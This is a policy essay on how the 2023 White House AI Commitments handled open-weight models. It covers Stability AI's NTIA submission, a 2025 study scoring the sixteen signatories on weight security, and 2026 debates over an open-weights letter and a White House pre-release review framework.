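Suppose red-teaming shows that a new model produces working malware in one attempt out of twenty. A company that sells API access can launch with a filter, watch what customers do and tighten the filter later. A company about to publish the weights has to decide once whether to release them. If the model is in scope, the Commitments require both companies to test it and report on the tests, but neither has promised to withhold a model because of any particular result.

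The obvious reply is that the signatories had no agreed position on open release to write down. In Ee and O'Brien's summary, supporters of open release say that it makes developers more accountable and lets many outsiders help with safety, while supporters of controlled access point to misuse. Ee and O'Brien added that both sides had business incentives. Meta had just released Llama 2 and might well have refused to sign a pledge with a strict threshold.

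The objection explains why the commitments lacked a risk threshold better than it explains why they lacked a procedure. Companies that disagree about how much danger is too much can still promise that a senior manager will read the test results before a release and that outside experts will test the final version. Both rules would also have suited closed developers, though they matter more for open-weight models. Meta later included sign-off by senior officials in its own framework, so the idea was evidently acceptable to a company that publishes weights.

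### Duties that fall on the wrong company

Stability AI argued against uniform duties in paragraph 29 of its March 2024 submission to NTIA. It was discussing future regulation rather than the Commitments, but the reasoning also applies to them.

Stability AI warned of rules that appear to treat open and closed models alike but burden open ones more. Its main example was the European Union's AI Act. Until the last weeks of negotiation, the draft would have required testing, record-keeping and registration for every model, whether from a corporate lab or a single researcher who had fine-tuned an existing model. The EU then partly exempted free and open-source models, except those trained with more than a set amount of computation.

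The company also objected to rules that treat a model's developer as its deployer. A duty to watermark or label AI output, if drafted too broadly, could fall on "upstream" developers who publish weights but have no part in the finished product and can't make its operator keep a watermark on. Stability AI wanted lawmakers to assign such duties precisely, in proportion to risk and according to each company's role.

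The objection is a fair criticism of the watermarking promise, as the removable watermarking code in Stability AI's open releases shows. It is much weaker against the weight-security pledge. Nobody downstream has the weights to protect until the developer shares them, so that duty falls on the right company.

The objection is also weaker because the Commitments applied to 16 companies, several of them among the largest in the world, and not to hobbyists or university researchers. Stability AI conceded that a corporate lab might have been able to meet the EU's draft requirements. The September text also allows responsibilities to differ by role, though each signatory can decide what its role requires.

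Wang and colleagues also doubted the "one-size-fits-all approach", mainly because some signatories barely develop models and so have few weights to secure. They recommended tailoring commitments to particular companies or to roles in the supply chain. The White House did something similar in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to match the platforms they run.

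Companies do not divide neatly into open and closed, because some, including Google and Stability AI, offer both open and closed models. Any tailored duty would have to apply to individual models, and change when a developer changes how it offers a model.

### How the 2025 study scored the signatories

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company met 53% of the indicators. Meta met 20 of the 30 (66.7%) and Stability AI met 11 (36.7%).

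The three indicators for weight security are cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Where an indicator depended on the model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship. The table leaves out Palantir and Scale AI, which the study represented by their products AIP and Donovan.

| Company | Flagship scored | Weights published | Weight security (out of 3) | All 30 indicators |
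|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | No | 2 | 83% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 2 | 80% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Yes | 2 | 73% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | No | 1 | 77% |
| Amazon | Nova | No | 1 | 67% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | Yes | 0 | 67% |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | Yes | 0 | 53% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | Yes | 0 | 50% |
| Salesforce | XGen | Yes | 0 | 50% |
| Cohere | Command R+ | Yes | 0 | 43% |
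| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Yes | 0 | 37% |
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | No | 0 | 37% |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 | No | 0 | 37% |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence models | No | 0 | 13% |

The scores for weight security match membership of the Frontier Model Forum more closely than they match whether a company's flagship model is open or closed. Every company that earned a point belonged to the Forum, and Meta was the only member that earned none. The seven companies with open flagships earned 2 of a possible 21 points, and the seven with closed flagships earned 6, but Adobe, Inflection and Apple also earned none. Large companies at the frontier may simply publish more about their security.

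A company could also score zero despite protecting its weights, because the researchers gave the point only if they found a good enough public document. The companies had never promised to publish details of their security, and Wang and colleagues accept that too much detail could help an attacker. They also note that at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure is possible.

The standard of proof may also have varied. Inflection lost the point for staff access because it described limits on access to data and code but not specifically to weights. Microsoft gained the same point for what the researchers summarised as access controls on its "AI technology". Their source was a 2023 document, which predates Phi-4.

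### Whether publishing weights cost a company points

The tables behind the scores give a reason for each decision, and none of the reasons under weight security mentions that Meta or Stability AI publishes weights. All three of Stability AI's entries are "No relevant evidence found". For Meta, the researchers found no specific description of how it secures Llama weights. Meta had said in a document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so. The entry for staff access repeats the sentence about insider threats word for word, which looks like a copying error.

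This is a weakness in the scores. Stability AI had already published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and Meta had published those of Llama 3.3, so the pledge no longer required either company to secure those files.

The researchers gave some companies full marks for duties that didn't apply to them. Companies whose flagship models don't generate audio or images received full marks for watermarking by default, and Palantir did for weight security because, to the researchers' knowledge, it was not a frontier model developer. If they had treated published weights the same way, Stability AI would have scored 14 out of 30 (47%) and Meta 23 (77%), the same as Google.

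Full marks would have been too generous, though, because Stability AI still held the unreleased weights of the original SD3 Large, and Meta was presumably training successors to Llama 3.3. Meta also said it intended to detect insider threats, which suggests that it considered them relevant. It would have been fairer to ask each company how it protects a model before release, whatever it does with the model afterwards.

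Openness also came up elsewhere in the scoring but helped neither company. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Stability AI's open releases let others do better safety research, but gave the company no point for advancing that research itself. Meta said it met the information-sharing promise by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave credit for sharing only when it went beyond public disclosure. Meta still earned a point for sharing with other companies because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

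Palantir is also the reason the paper contains two averages for weight security. The abstract's average of 17% (8 points out of 48) counts Palantir as zero, while the results section's 22.9% (11 out of 48) includes Palantir's three default points. Including those points also reduces the number of companies with zero from eleven to ten and raises Palantir's overall score from 36.7% to 47%. The other 15 companies average 18% on weight security. The scores of Meta and Stability AI are the same in every version.

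### From NTIA's advice to the open-weights letter

In July 2024, the US government took up the question the Commitments had avoided, in an NTIA report on open-weight models. The agency advised against restricting the models for now, having found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. These recommendations were largely what Stability AI had asked for.

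The argument returned two years later, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Its 25 original signatories included five companies that had made the 2023 Commitments: IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), adds Amazon, Cohere, Google, OpenAI and Scale AI to the signatories.

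Ten of the 16 signatories of the Commitments backed the letter, including several whose best models are closed. The other six, Adobe, Anthropic, Apple, Inflection, Salesforce and Stability AI, are not on the longer list. Absence from the list is poor evidence that a company disagrees with the letter, though Stability AI's absence is surprising given what it told NTIA in 2024.

The letter's signatories concede that modified versions of an open model are hard to trace, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that thieves can breach closed models too. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That principle is for governments deciding whether to regulate. It would not help a company whose tests show that an unreleased model is dangerous, because the harm has not happened yet. Ee and O'Brien's question was still unresolved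 three years after they asked it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" but rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders. He proposed mandatory safety testing for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of protecting its own business. Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American labs from competition, but said this had never been his aim.

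### The 2026 review framework and its exemption

The White House took the opposite approach, at least at first. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release so that officials can assess its cybersecurity risks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models.

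Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) added that, according to a person familiar with the briefing, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

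The exemption may not have lasted. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 5 August that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that by 13 August the White House was preparing to make that change. Outsiders could not check this, because the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Open-source developers had mostly missed the private preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. If the White House extended the framework, it would apply to companies that had little chance to comment on it.

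The White House gave no public reason for the exemption at the time. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two: a safety review achieves little if anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards, and an exemption might encourage American companies to publish more models that compete with China's. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said the administration was "extremely interested" in building up American open source.

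The point about safeguards seems to me to cut the other way.
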